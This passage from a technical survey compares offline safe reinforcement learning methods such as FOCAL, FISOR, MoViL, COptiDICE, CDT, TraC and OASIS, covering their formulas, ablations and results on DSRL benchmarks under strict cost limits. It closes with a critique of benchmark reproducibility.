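Keswani and colleagues compare how the two kinds of training respond to critic errors. In weighted cloning, an example's update is $e^{\hat A/\tau}v$, where $\hat A$ is the estimated advantage, $\tau$ is a temperature and $v$ is the gradient that makes the logged action more likely. Suppose the error in $\hat A$ is normally distributed across training runs, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The variance of the update is then

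$$\lVert v\rVert^2\, e^{2A^*/\tau}\; e^{2\mu/\tau + \sigma^2/\tau^2}\big(e^{\sigma^2/\tau^2}-1\big),$$

where $A^*$ is the true advantage. For FOCAL's value term, the variance is at most

$$\lambda^2\; \mathrm{tr}F\;\, \mathbb E_{\hat a}\big[\sigma^2(s,\hat a)\big].$$

Here $\lambda$ is the step size, $\sigma^2(s,\hat a)$ is the variance of the critic's error for a generated action, and $\mathrm{tr}F$ measures how strongly the distribution of generated actions responds to changes in the network.

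If $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = \tau$, the variance in weighted cloning is about 4.7 times the squared size of the error-free update. Doubling $\sigma$ raises this variance more than 600-fold, to about 2,900 times the squared size, but raises FOCAL's bound only fourfold. Weighted cloning is more sensitive because it exponentiates the estimate, so one large error can let a single example dominate a batch.

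The result depends on several assumptions. FOCAL's critic errors must have finite variance but need not be normally distributed. Its decoder must add Gaussian noise of fixed size and vary smoothly with its parameters, and the critics must stay fixed during the policy update. The result also compares an exact formula with an upper bound whose factor $\mathrm{tr}F$ could be large. Most importantly, the formula for weighted cloning assumes uncapped weights. FISOR caps them, which bounds the variance but gives good and very good actions the same weight once they reach the cap.

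The experiment is therefore more relevant to practice than the theorem. Keswani and colleagues replaced FOCAL's gradient terms with weighted cloning under FISOR's caps and left everything else unchanged. On AntVelocity and DroneCircle, the weighted version's cost varied more during training and exceeded the limit several times, while the gradient version's cost stayed below it. A steady cost during training is useful in practice because an offline developer cannot test each saved policy to find a safe one.

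### Sampling near danger

In use, FOCAL narrows the range of actions it considers as the estimated hazard rises. It draws codes with standard deviation

$$\sigma_z(s) = \min\big(1,\, \max(0.1,\, -V_h(s))\big).$$

A state with a hazard of −1 gets the full sampling range, one at −0.5 gets half, and any state above −0.1 gets a tenth. Narrow sampling keeps the decoder near its most typical action for that state. FOCAL draws 16 candidates and removes those with $Q_h > 0$. It then takes the remaining candidate with the highest estimated reward or, if none remain, the one of the 16 with the lowest hazard. FISOR always takes the candidate with the lowest hazard, even when all 16 look safe, which gives up reward for no clear gain in safety.

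Keswani and colleagues compared this adaptive range with fixed ones. Each cell gives reward, then cost.

| Sampling range | CarGoal1 | DroneRun | AntVelocity | CarRun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.61 / 0.80 | 0.58 / 0.58 | 0.81 / 0.00 | 0.83 / 0.00 |
| Fixed at 0.1 | 0.59 / 1.43 | 0.58 / 1.33 | 0.74 / 0.00 | 0.75 / 0.00 |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 0.62 / 1.36 | 0.56 / 1.26 | 0.77 / 0.00 | 0.82 / 0.00 |
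| Fixed at 1.0 | 0.62 / 1.63 | 0.56 / 0.80 | 0.76 / 0.00 | 0.82 / 0.00 |

Only the adaptive range met the limit on all four tasks. The narrowest fixed range was unsafe on two of them, so typical actions are not necessarily safe. The evidence for the safety benefit comes from CarGoal1 and DroneRun, where FOCAL's cost also varied noticeably between training runs (standard deviations of 0.33 and 0.38).

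The number of candidates had a smaller effect on safety. On five other tasks, FOCAL met the limit even with a single candidate, so training alone was enough to meet it. Increasing the number of candidates from one to 16 raised reward on Hopper from 0.50 to 0.83 and cut cost from 0.40 to 0. Reward was slightly lower with 64 candidates than with 16 on all five tasks.

Decoding in one step also makes FOCAL fast. On Walker2dVelocity, 1,000 steps took 1.43 seconds, including the simulation, compared with about 18 seconds for FISOR. CPQ took less than a second but exceeded the cost limit. But FOCAL takes about three hours to train on an A100 graphics processor, whereas Zheng and colleagues report about 45 minutes for FISOR on an RTX 3090. *EpiFlow* (2026) also trains a one-step policy for speed. It first finds the highest level of performance that is still feasible in each state, then trains the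 policy to stay close to a slower generative model of the log.

### How often the hazard critic is wrong

All of these steps depend on the hazard critic, so Keswani and colleagues checked its judgements against actual violations. They called a step unsafe if a violation occurred at that step or later in the episode. The critic approved the chosen action at 12.5% of unsafe steps on CarCircle, 22.1% on AntCircle and 25.7% on DroneRun. Across five tasks, it also rejected the chosen action at 9% to 32% of safe steps.

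These rates depend on the policy as well as the critic, because the critic may correctly approve an action that leaves a safe continuation open and the policy may then fail to follow it. Even so, the critic approves up to a quarter of the steps before a violation, so its approval is weak evidence of safety. Keswani and colleagues suggest penalising hazard estimates for actions that the log covers poorly.

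### Restricting the codes instead of classifying states

An autoencoder can also confine a policy to safer actions without identifying which states are feasible. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Koirala, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduces one such method, LSPC, and FOCAL builds on its code. LSPC trains ordinary reward and cost critics on the log, then trains the autoencoder by cloning logged actions with weights $e^{\lambda(V_c - Q_c)}$, so that it mostly reproduces low-cost actions. Latent codes near the centre of the normal distribution should then decode into the most typical of these actions.

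One version, LSPC-S, samples only from this central region. The other, LSPC-O, adds a network that chooses a code to maximise reward but keeps every coordinate between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. The decoder stays frozen while this network trains, so maximising reward cannot change which actions the codes produce. A larger $\epsilon$ makes the policy less conservative.

In the two-leg example, the cost weights suppress the shortcut but are the same for fast and slow driving on leg one, since both can continue onto the careful road. The reward stage can then select fast driving on that leg. Koirala and colleagues keep the unsafe trajectories for this reason.

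They also bound how far the policy's cost can exceed the limit:

$$C(\pi) - \kappa \;\le\; \frac{2C_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(\sqrt{\varepsilon_1/2} + \sqrt{\varepsilon_2/2}\right).$$

Here $\varepsilon_1$ bounds the KL divergence from the learned policy to the autoencoder's safe policy, and $\varepsilon_2$ bounds the divergence from that safe policy to the optimal one. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is uninformative unless $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are both below roughly 0.00001. The second divergence is infinite if the autoencoder sometimes produces an action that the optimal policy never takes, which is likely when the optimal policy is deterministic.

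Koirala and colleagues averaged results over three cost limits and found LSPC-O safe on all 28 tasks. Its average reward was higher than LSPC-S's in each simulator, for example 0.54 against 0.32 in Bullet-Safety-Gym. Keswani and colleagues reran LSPC under a single, stricter limit for each simulator, and it exceeded the limit on 11 of 26 tasks. On one MetaDrive task (easy road, sparse traffic), the stricter limit explains the difference, because the raw cost was about 8 in both papers. On CarButton1, however, the raw cost rose from about 4 to 34, which the stricter limit does not explain. Keswani and colleagues used the official code and settings, so LSPC's safety may vary considerably between training runs.

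### Extending the horizon one step at a time

Wang and Zhang argue that a discounted hazard is a poor basis for classification, because values from distant violations fade and the zero threshold loses its exact meaning. Their method, Monotone Viability Learning (MoViL, November 2026), replaces the hazard with a series of yes-or-no questions. Let $\mathcal K_0$ be the states that are safe now. Each further set keeps only the states from which some action leads back into the previous set:

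$$\mathcal K_{k+1} = \mathcal K_k \cap \{s : \text{some action leads to } \mathcal K_k \text{ with certainty}\}.$$

The set $\mathcal K_k$ contains the states from which an agent can stay safe for at least $k$ more steps. The sets can only shrink as $k$ grows, and under mild conditions they converge to the set of feasible states.

Offline, MoViL labels a transition 1 if it has no violation and ends in the previous set, and 0 otherwise. A network estimates the probability of a 1 in each state, and MoViL keeps the state if this probability is at least 0.1. It keeps the two-leg junction, where half the logged actions succeed, and would reject it only if fewer than one driver in ten had been careful. MoViL cannot restore a state it wrongly removes, and losing that state may make it remove earlier states too. It therefore always keeps a recorded state in $\mathcal K_k$ if at least $k$ safe steps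 followed it in the log.

Wang and Zhang prove that the learned sets contain no infeasible states in the limit if transitions are deterministic and the probability estimates are accurate enough. The sets also retain any group of safe states in which logged actions stay within the group often enough.

The test of the classification used a simulated car that moves at constant speed and steers around a circular obstacle, a problem small enough to solve numerically. MoViL wrongly rejected 0.62% of feasible states and wrongly accepted 0.42% of infeasible ones. FISOR accepted no infeasible states but rejected 5.52% of feasible ones. A method that used the car's exact equations was about as accurate as MoViL but took 65 times as long to train.

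FISOR's caution more likely comes from the reversed expectile than from its discounted values, which Wang and Zhang give as the cause. Near the obstacle, many of the randomly chosen steering actions in the log lead to a crash, and at $\omega = 0.9$ their hazards raise the estimate. Discounting alone would cause the opposite error, because it lowers the hazard of distant violations and can never raise a feasible state's hazard above zero.

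MoViL removes trajectories with a cost above 10, then clones a simple policy from the fifth of the remaining trajectories with the highest reward. A separate pair of networks, trained on the whole log, estimates the probability that an action leads safely into the feasible set. If the cloned policy's action scores at least 0.99, the agent takes it. Otherwise, the agent compares that action with nine variations of it and takes the one with the lowest predicted cost. A score of 0.99 still leaves some risk. If every approved action had a 1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in 200 steps would be 87%.

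MoViL met the cost limit of 10 on all 17 tasks and would also have met a limit of 5 on every task. Its normalised cost averaged 0.04 in Bullet-Safety-Gym and 0.03 in MetaDrive. Without the safety check, the cloned policy earned slightly more reward in Bullet-Safety-Gym, but its average cost came close to the limit. Always choosing the action with the lowest predicted cost gave much less reward than the full method and a higher cost. This may be because the cost critic estimates the cost that would follow if the agent went back to the logged behaviour, which is not what happens when the agent relies on the critic at every step.

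MoViL learns what is dangerous from the whole log but how to act from only the safe part. In the two-leg example with a limit below 1, the cloned policy would come from the slow trips alone. The safety check would classify fast driving on leg one as safe, but it only examines actions that the cloned policy proposes, so the robot would keep driving slowly.

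## Methods that reweight, condition on or generate data

Imitating only the safe trajectories, as MoViL does, reduces reward, and imitating the full log repeats its violations. Several methods keep the unsafe trajectories but change what the policy imitates, either by giving the logged data new weights or labels or by using the log to generate new data.

### Weights for single transitions

Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *COptiDICE*, compare how often the best permitted policy would take an action in a state with how often the log contains it:

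$$w(s,a) = \frac{d^*(s,a)}{d^{\mathcal D}(s,a)}.$$

Here $d^*$ and $d^{\mathcal D}$ are the shares of steps spent on each state-action pair, with later steps discounted. Without discounting, the weights in the two-leg example with a cost limit of 0.1 are as follows.

| Logged choice | Share in the log | Share under the best policy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow on leg one | 50% | 0% | 0 |
| Fast on leg one | 50% | 100% | 2 |
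| Careful on leg two | 50% | 90% | 1.8 |
| Shortcut on leg two | 50% | 10% | 0.2 |

Weighted behaviour cloning with these numbers gives a return of 5.4 and a cost of 0.1, the best result the logged actions allow. It works because each transition is weighted separately, so the fast first leg of an unsafe trip counts double while the shortcut that followed it gets almost no weight.

COptiDICE has to find the weights without knowing the best policy. It searches for the distribution $d$ that maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from the log, subject to the cost limit and a flow condition. The flow condition says that a policy can leave a state only as often as it starts there or arrives there. The cost limit has the usual multiplier $\lambda$, and the flow condition has a multiplier $\nu(s)$ for each state, which acts as a state value. The solution is

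$$w(s,a) = \max\!\big(0,\ (f')^{-1}(e/\alpha)\big), \qquad e = r - \lambda c + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s')] - \nu(s),$$

where $f$ is the convex function that defines the penalty and $\alpha$ is the penalty's weight. With $f(w) = \tfrac12(w-1)^2$, for example, the weight is $\max(0, 1 + e/\alpha)$. A transition with $e = 0$ keeps a weight of 1, and one with $e$ below $-\alpha$ drops out. As $\alpha$ grows, every weight approaches 1 and the method becomes plain cloning.

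COptiDICE finds $\lambda$ and $\nu$ by solving a single convex minimisation, whereas BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag train a policy, critics and a multiplier against one another. The problem is no longer convex once a neural network represents $\nu$. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* points out that the weights are not themselves a policy, so COptiDICE needs the cloning step to extract one.

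The estimated cost of the new policy is the weighted average of the logged costs, here $0.5 \times 0.2 \times 1 = 0.1$. Driving off-road has no weight because no logged transition contains it. But the weights contain errors, and a first version of COptiDICE that limited this estimate often exceeded the cost limit. Lee and colleagues therefore limit a pessimistic estimate, which is the highest cost that any reweighting of the logged samples can give while staying within a KL divergence $\epsilon$ of the log. A larger $\epsilon$ makes the policy more cautious. This guards against having too few samples of a known danger, but a danger absent from the log still has an estimated cost of 0.

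Lee and colleagues tested both versions on 10,000 small random problems with a cost limit of 0.1. When the behaviour policy's cost was slightly too high, at 0.11, the first version and all the baselines seriously violated the limit. Only the pessimistic version generally met it, and it gave up reward when the log was small. The researchers also tested the methods on a simulated walker, using logs with 80%, 50% and 20% safe trajectories. Reward and cost rose for every method as the log became less safe. The first version severely violated the limit on the mostly unsafe log, while the pessimistic version controlled cost better.

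### Conditioning on reward and cost

The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) learns to imitate every trajectory, safe or unsafe. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each logged action from the recent states and actions and from the reward and cost still to come in that trajectory. In use, the developer replaces the future reward and cost with a target reward and the cost limit. After each step, CDT subtracts the reward and cost just received from these targets, so a robot with a target cost of 10 that incurs a cost of 1 continues with a target of 9. *CORMA* (2026), which presents a method for several constraints at once, describes the same update.

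A single trained Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) can work with many cost limits, whereas a Lagrangian method needs a new training run for each. In tests, CDT's actual cost followed the target and stayed below it, even for targets above any cost in the log.

On the two-leg log, CDT labels slow driving at the start with reward 2 and cost 0, and fast driving with reward 9 and cost 1. A request for reward 2 at cost 0 produces a slow, careful trip. A request for reward 5 at cost 0, which describes the stitched trip, matches neither label. Every fast driver went on to take the shortcut, so the log contains no example of fast driving with zero cost to come. A Bellman update would correct the fast-driving label by using the value of the better choice at the junction, whereas CDT's labels record only what the logged driver did next.

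Requests that match nothing in the log are also a safety problem, because the model may meet the reward target but exceed the cost target. Liu and colleagues add relabelled data to prevent this. For a request with more reward than any logged trajectory achieved at that cost, they take the highest-reward trajectory within the cost target and raise its labels to match the request. CDT then learns to respond to such requests with the behaviour in that trajectory. This improves safety by treating every unseen combination of reward and cost as impossible. In the two-leg example, CDT would learn to drive slowly when asked for reward 5 at cost 0, although that request is achievable.

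On five Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks with a cost limit of 10, CDT averaged a reward of 0.83 and a cost of 0.72 times the limit, and it stayed within the limit on every task. A policy cloned from the safe trajectories averaged a reward of 0.71 and a cost of 0.39 times the limit. Without the relabelled data, CDT's average cost rose to 1.54 times the limit, and it exceeded the limit on every task. A deterministic version, which did not sample actions from a distribution as CDT does, averaged 4.55 times the limit, mostly because its cost on CarRun was 17.53 times the limit.

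### When a good outcome was luck

CDT's labels describe outcomes, which depend on chance as well as on the action. Suppose again that the shortcut causes a violation on 20 of the 100 logged trips that take it. The other 80 are labelled with reward 9 and cost 0. If a developer asks for reward 9 at cost 0, CDT always takes the shortcut, because every logged trip with those labels took it. The average cost is then 0.2, twice a limit of 0.1.

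This is the same selection by luck that affects safe-only filtering, but it happens when the developer makes the request. CDT also trained on the unlucky trips, but they were labelled (9, 1), which the request excludes. Another problem is that the update rule sets the target cost to −1 after an unlucky violation, and no logged step has that label.

Liu and colleagues assume that a policy can reliably reproduce any trajectory in the log, and they leave highly random tasks out of scope. They acknowledge that a few lucky trajectories can spoil the relabelling, so they draw each relabelled trajectory from the neighbourhood of the best safe one and remove trajectories from sparse regions of the cost-reward plot. These remedies can deal with a rare fluke, but they would not remove the 80 lucky shortcuts, which form one of the densest groups in the log.

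COptiDICE has a milder version of the problem. It computes each weight from one recorded next state, while the exact formula uses an average over all possible next states. Lee and colleagues show that the two are equal when transitions are deterministic. When transitions are random, an action that led to a good outcome by chance can get more weight than the same action with a bad outcome.

### Desirable and undesirable trajectories

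TraC, by Gong, Kumar and Varakantham (2025), in *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification*, uses unsafe trajectories as examples of what to avoid. It ranks the safe trajectories by reward and marks the top $x$% as desirable. The bottom $y$% and all unsafe trajectories count as undesirable. Each trajectory $\tau$ then gets a score,

$$\psi(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t\, \alpha \log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

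where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a clone of the whole log. The score is positive when the new policy makes the trajectory more likely than the clone does. With $\sigma(\psi) = 1/(1+e^{-\psi})$, training minimises $-\log\sigma(\psi)$ for desirable trajectories and $-\log(1-\sigma(\psi))$ for undesirable ones.

Once an undesirable trajectory's score is well below zero, lowering it further does little to improve TraC's objective. A simpler objective, the log-probability of desirable actions minus that of undesirable ones, could be improved forever by making undesirable actions ever less likely, because log-probability has no lower bound.

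TraC needs no critic or Lagrange multiplier. The table shows the average normalised reward and cost on DSRL that Gong and colleagues report for the three benchmark limits.

| Simulator | COptiDICE | CDT | TraC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium, 21 tasks | 0.37 / 2.65 | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.40 / 0.92 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym, 8 tasks | 0.55 / 2.55 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.61 / 0.52 |
| MetaDrive, 9 tasks | 0.58 / 2.77 | 0.42 / 0.80 | 0.53 / 0.55 |
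| Tasks within the limit | 8 of 38 | 21 of 38 | 34 of 38 |

Cloning the safe trajectories meets the limit on 31 tasks, so TraC is only slightly safer, but TraC earns more reward in every simulator. The gap is widest in MetaDrive, where TraC earns 0.53 and cloning earns 0.18.

The proportions had different effects on the two tasks that Gong and colleagues examined. On AntCircle, marking more of the safe trajectories as desirable lowered cost and left reward unchanged, and cost was lowest when no safe trajectory was marked as undesirable. On a MetaDrive task with a medium road and medium traffic, raising either percentage lowered both reward and cost. The final settings were $x=50$ and $y=0$ in Bullet-Safety-Gym, $x=50$ and $y=50$ in Safety-Gymnasium, and $x=25$ and $y=0$ in MetaDrive. A developer who cannot test policies would have no obvious way to choose among these settings.

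A second setting, $\eta$, is the total weight of the desirable trajectories divided by that of the undesirable ones. Raising it from 0.25 to 2 lowered reward from 0.21 to 0.14 on CarPush1 and from 0.74 to 0.66 on the MetaDrive task. Gong and colleagues attribute the drop to a smaller weight on desirable data, but by their definition raising $\eta$ increases that weight, so the cause remains unclear.

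Training TraC on only the undesirable trajectories gave very low reward and sometimes very high cost, because a policy can learn to avoid bad behaviour without learning what to do instead. Training on only the desirable trajectories gave high reward and fairly low cost, and using both worked best. Much of TraC's advantage over cloning all the safe trajectories may therefore come from selecting the most rewarding ones.

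When TraC did not start from a policy cloned from the log, its average reward in Bullet-Safety-Gym fell from 0.61 to 0.12 and its cost rose from 0.52 to 2.71. Gong and colleagues also replaced the cloned policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the score with a uniform distribution, which raised average cost to 0.99. Nearly all of that increase came from one of the eight tasks, AntCircle. Starting from the cloned policy therefore seems to matter more than keeping it in the score.

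TraC gives every step of a trajectory the same label. In the two-leg log with a limit below 1, the fast trips are undesirable, so training makes both the shortcut and fast driving less likely. Only fast, careful trips among the desirable ones could offset this. Gong and colleagues use segments covering three quarters of a trajectory in Safety-Gymnasium and one quarter in MetaDrive, which somewhat limits how many steps share a label.

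### Learning cost from unwanted examples

The methods described so far need costs, or at least a label for every trajectory. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) uses only 50 trajectories marked as unwanted and 200 unlabelled ones that mix safe and unsafe behaviour. An operator might, for instance, have records of accidents and a large archive that nobody has reviewed.

SafeMIL trains a network to give each state-action pair a cost between 0 and 1. It compares two bags of $K$ trajectory segments, one from the unwanted trajectories and one from the unlabelled ones, and trains the network to predict a higher average cost for the unwanted bag. Comparing single trajectories would be unreliable because an unlabelled trajectory may also be unsafe. If a share $p$ of the unlabelled trajectories is safe, a bag of $K$ whole trajectories contains at least one safe one with probability $1-(1-p)^K$.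 At $p = 10\%$, this probability is 10% for a single trajectory, 81% for 16 and nearly 100% for 128, the bag size in the main experiments.

The policy then clones the unlabelled trajectories with weights $e^{-\hat C(\tau)/\beta}$, where $\hat C(\tau)$ is the predicted total cost. With $\beta = 0.5$, each extra unit of predicted cost divides a trajectory's weight by about 7.4.

On six DSRL tasks, SafeMIL had the lowest cost on four, and the median improvement over the best baseline was 3.7-fold, but on PointCircle2 its cost was eight times that of the best baseline. Both ratios count only the cost above that of a reference policy, which COptiDICE learned from the true rewards and costs. On PointButton1, every method had a lower cost than the reference, so the ratio means little. Matching the reference is also weak evidence of safety, because COptiDICE exceeds the benchmark limit on five of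 these six tasks in Gong and colleagues' results, although it trained on different selections of the data.

*OSIL*, by the same three researchers, also learns to predict higher costs for unwanted trajectories. A second loss gives steps from the same short segment similar internal representations. OSIL's cost critic trains on the predicted costs, so the policy can learn to choose lower-cost actions within a trajectory, whereas SafeMIL only weights whole trajectories. OSIL's average cost over the same six tasks was nearly 2.8 times lower than the best baseline's, with costs measured relative to those of a CDT policy trained with true rewards and costs.

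Replacing the predicted costs with the true ones made almost no difference on the three speed-limited tasks and improved results on PointCircle2. On PointGoal1 and PointButton1, policies trained with predicted costs had low cost but earned less reward than those trained with true costs. On PointCircle2, performance worsened as the number of unwanted trajectories fell from 50 to 5, and as the share of mislabelled ones rose to half. When the unwanted examples had low reward as well as high cost, neither OSIL nor the baselines learned a safe policy on either task tested. A robot can earn little reward in many ways, and a small set of examples covers few of them.

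Here too, labels for whole trajectories do not identify which part made a trajectory unwanted. If every unwanted trip in the archive involves driving fast and then taking the shortcut, and no trip involves driving fast and then carefully, the cost network has no basis for assigning more cost to the shortcut than to the speed. The predicted costs also have no fixed unit. The version of SafeMIL used in the experiments and OSIL's training loss both lower predicted cost without enforcing a limit, so a developer cannot use either one to require an average cost of at most 10.

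### Generating the missing trajectories

Reweighting can only use what the log contains. Yao and colleagues tested this before building OASIS, their data generator. They weighted each trajectory by its reward and the distance between its cost and the limit, then trained a policy on the reweighted log. This worked when the log covered the full range of behaviour but failed on a tempting log, which had few safe trajectories to upweight. The printed formula, $e^{R^2 + (C-\kappa)^2}$, would favour trajectories with costs far above the limit, so it probably lacks a minus sign.

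OASIS trains a diffusion model on short sequences of states from the whole log, labelled with their reward and cost. To generate data, the model starts from a logged state and turns random noise into the states that follow, conditioned on a low target cost and a high target reward. A second network infers which action would lead from each state to the next, and two more networks estimate the reward and cost of each step. BCQ-Lag then trains a policy on the generated transitions.

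In the two-leg example, conditioning on a reward of 5 and a cost of 0 could produce the fast, careful trip that nobody drove. CDT conditions on a similar target when it acts. OASIS does so beforehand to generate training data, and BCQ-Lag can still apply Bellman updates to that data.

The table shows results on the tempting logs with a cost limit of 20. Yao and colleagues also tried a variational autoencoder as the generator, again with BCQ-Lag.

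| Task | COptiDICE | CDT | Autoencoder data | OASIS data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 0.63 / 3.13 | 0.35 / 1.56 | 0.25 / 1.40 | 0.28 / 0.79 |
| CarRun | 0.90 / 0.28 | 0.96 / 0.67 | 0.88 / 0.00 | 0.85 / 0.02 |
| DroneRun | 0.71 / 3.87 | 0.84 / 7.56 | 0.21 / 2.80 | 0.13 / 0.79 |
| BallCircle | 0.73 / 2.83 | 0.73 / 1.36 | 0.49 / 1.39 | 0.70 / 0.45 |
| CarCircle | 0.52 / 3.56 | 0.71 / 2.39 | 0.60 / 1.77 | 0.76 / 0.89 |
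| DroneCircle | 0.35 / 0.12 | 0.17 / 1.08 | 0.01 / 3.31 | 0.60 / 0.25 |

OASIS meets the limit on all six tasks, COptiDICE on two, and CDT and the autoencoder version on one each. The autoencoder produced nearly the same data whatever reward and cost Yao and colleagues requested, so generating data helps only if the generated data change with the request. On BallCircle, OASIS needed less than 2% as much generated data as there was in the original log.

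Some training runs were unsafe even though the average cost was within the limit. On CarCircle, the cost over three runs had a mean of 0.89 and a standard deviation of 0.59, so at least one run must have exceeded the limit. The same is true of DroneRun. On BallCircle, the cost of OASIS rose from 0.45 with 20 denoising steps to 0.99 with 40, although Yao and colleagues describe the method as robust to the number of steps.

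Generated transitions can also be wrong. If a developer requests reward 9 at cost 0 on the two-leg route, the diffusion model still produces a sequence, even though no real trip meets the request. The sequence might skip the dangerous part of the shortcut. The second network would infer an action for that jump even if no action could cause it, and the cost network might label the step safe. BCQ-Lag would then learn from false evidence that the shortcut has zero cost. Its closeness constraint would not help, because it keeps the policy near the generated data, which includes the false transition. OASIS makes such requests less likely by tying the target cost to the limit and choosing the target reward based on the original data. It has no counterpart to CDT's relabelling for handling impossible requests.

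Yao and colleagues bound how far the final policy's cost can exceed the limit:

$$C(\pi)-\kappa \;\le\; \frac{2C_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\Big(\tilde{\mathcal O}\big(\varepsilon_{\text{score}}\sqrt{K}\big) + B + \sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{inv}}/2} + \sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{reg}}/2}\Big).$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{score}}$ is the diffusion model's error over $K$ denoising steps, $\varepsilon_{\text{inv}}$ is the error of the inferred actions, and $\varepsilon_{\text{reg}}$ is the policy's divergence from the generated data. The term $B$ depends on the task and on $K$, and remains even if every network is perfect. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $C_{\max} = 1$, an $\varepsilon_{\text{inv}}$ of 0.001 alone permits an excess of 4.5, about half the training limit of 8.7, which is equivalent to a limit of 20 over 200 steps. The bound has no term for errors in the generated cost labels. It assumes that the policy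 ends up close to the generated data, regardless of how a mislabelled shortcut affects the critics.

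## What benchmark results show about safety and reward

The theoretical bounds are too loose to rank these methods, so ranking them requires tests. In November 2026, Keswani and colleagues compared eight methods on 26 DSRL tasks, with strict cost limits of 10 in Safety-Gymnasium and 5 in each of the other two simulators.

### Eight methods under strict limits

Each cell in the table gives average normalised reward, then average normalised cost. The last column is the number of tasks on which a method's average cost met the limit.

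| Method | Safety-Gymnasium, 9 tasks | Bullet-Safety-Gym, 8 tasks | MetaDrive, 9 tasks | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning the whole log | 0.49 / 7.67 | 0.72 / 10.58 | 0.40 / 3.21 | 0 of 26 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.52 / 12.58 | 0.71 / 10.63 | 0.59 / 7.48 | 1 of 26 |
| COptiDICE | 0.32 / 6.96 | 0.55 / 7.64 | 0.63 / 10.26 | 2 of 26 |
| CDT | 0.61 / 3.65 | 0.63 / 2.09 | 0.25 / 1.45 | 10 of 26 |
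| CPQ | 0.05 / 11.51 | 0.32 / 5.28 | −0.06 / 0.24 | 12 of 26 |
| LSPC | 0.49 / 1.29 | 0.43 / 0.32 | 0.59 / 1.22 | 15 of 26 |
| FISOR | 0.33 / 0.39 | 0.39 / 0.10 | 0.36 / 0.25 | 26 of 26 |
| FOCAL | 0.47 / 0.39 | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.35 / 0.70 | 26 of 26 |

Only FISOR and FOCAL, which first estimate where safety is still possible, met the cost limit on every task. LSPC's cost averaged 1.29 in Safety-Gymnasium, where it met the limit on all five speed-limited tasks but on none of the four car tasks. Nine of CPQ's 12 safe results came from MetaDrive, where its reward was below zero on every task.

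FOCAL earns 0.02 less reward than a clone of the whole log in Safety-Gymnasium, 0.18 less in Bullet-Safety-Gym and 0.05 less in MetaDrive. FISOR earns 0.16, 0.33 and 0.04 less. The loss in Safety-Gymnasium is small partly because all three policies earn little on the hardest tasks. On CarButton1 and CarButton2, their rewards are close to zero, about the lowest return in the data, so the "safe" policies there do almost nothing useful. The clone is also a weak baseline because it copies unskilled drivers as closely as skilled ones. In MetaDrive, FOCAL earns 0.28 less than COptiDICE, which earns 0.63 at ten times the permitted cost.

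FOCAL's advantage over FISOR is clearest in Bullet-Safety-Gym, where it earns more reward on seven of eight tasks. In Safety-Gymnasium, its average reward is 0.14 higher at the same cost, but more than half of that gain comes from one task, the speed-limited Hopper, where FOCAL earns 0.83 and FISOR 0.14. In MetaDrive, the average rewards are almost equal, but FOCAL's cost is nearly three times as high, and FISOR earns more reward on six of the nine tasks.

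FOCAL has the highest reward among the safe methods on 11 of the 26 tasks, counting ties. On three MetaDrive tasks, LSPC stays within the limit and gets a higher reward than both feasibility methods. On the medium road with sparse traffic, for example, LSPC scores 0.94, FOCAL 0.64 and FISOR 0.42. A developer who has only logged data could not use this advantage, because LSPC breaks the limit on the other six MetaDrive tasks and the developer would have to test the policy to find out which ones.

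### Stronger results and conflicting reruns

MoViL, from the same month, has better results than FOCAL in MetaDrive. Wang and Zhang report a reward of 0.58 and a cost of 0.03 in MetaDrive, and 0.56 and 0.04 in Bullet-Safety-Gym. These costs are relative to a limit of 10, and halving the limit would only double them. Rewards seem comparable across the two papers, because FISOR, which ignores the cost limit in training, earns 0.40 in MetaDrive in one and 0.36 in the other. MoViL's lead over FOCAL in MetaDrive is therefore probably real. MoViL also earns more reward there than behaviour cloning on the whole log, because it imitates only the most rewarding fifth of the safe trajectories and so avoids copying poor driving. GSCO, which limits how far the policy can shift in the latent space of a generative model, also met the limit on all 17 tasks, but with less reward than MoViL. Neither result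 covers Safety-Gymnasium, where most methods have the most trouble.

O3SRL, which adjusts a penalty on cost and never classifies states, does nearly as well as FOCAL on the eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks. Under the same cost limit of 5, O3SRL's average reward and cost are 0.51 and 0.16, and FOCAL's are 0.54 and 0.17. Chemingui and colleagues also ran older methods on these tasks, and the table shows their averages beside those that Keswani and colleagues list.

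| Method | Listed with FOCAL | Run with O3SRL |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | 0.63 / 2.09 | 0.61 / 2.07 |
| COptiDICE | 0.55 / 7.64 | 0.55 / 8.80 |
| CPQ | 0.32 / 5.28 | 0.30 / 0.83 |
| FISOR | 0.39 / 0.10 | 0.37 / 0.54 |
| Cloning safe trajectories | not listed | 0.46 / 2.03 |

The two sets of results agree closely on all four average rewards and on the costs of CDT and COptiDICE, but CPQ's cost differs by a factor of six. On CarRun, CPQ's raw cost is about 52 in one set and 1 in the other, although the task and the limit are the same. FISOR broke the limit on two of the eight tasks in the rerun. On DroneRun, its raw cost is 2.75 in the first column's results and 12.6 in the rerun, while Wang and Zhang's reported figure works out to 5.7.

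The older figures matter because they still appear to be in use. Keswani and colleagues list 288 means for the six methods and 24 tasks that both papers cover, and all of them match the 2024 results of Zheng and colleagues to the second decimal. Keswani and colleagues describe running the standard implementations, but new training runs would be very unlikely to reproduce every number. The evidence for FISOR's perfect record therefore comes largely from one set of runs by its own developers.

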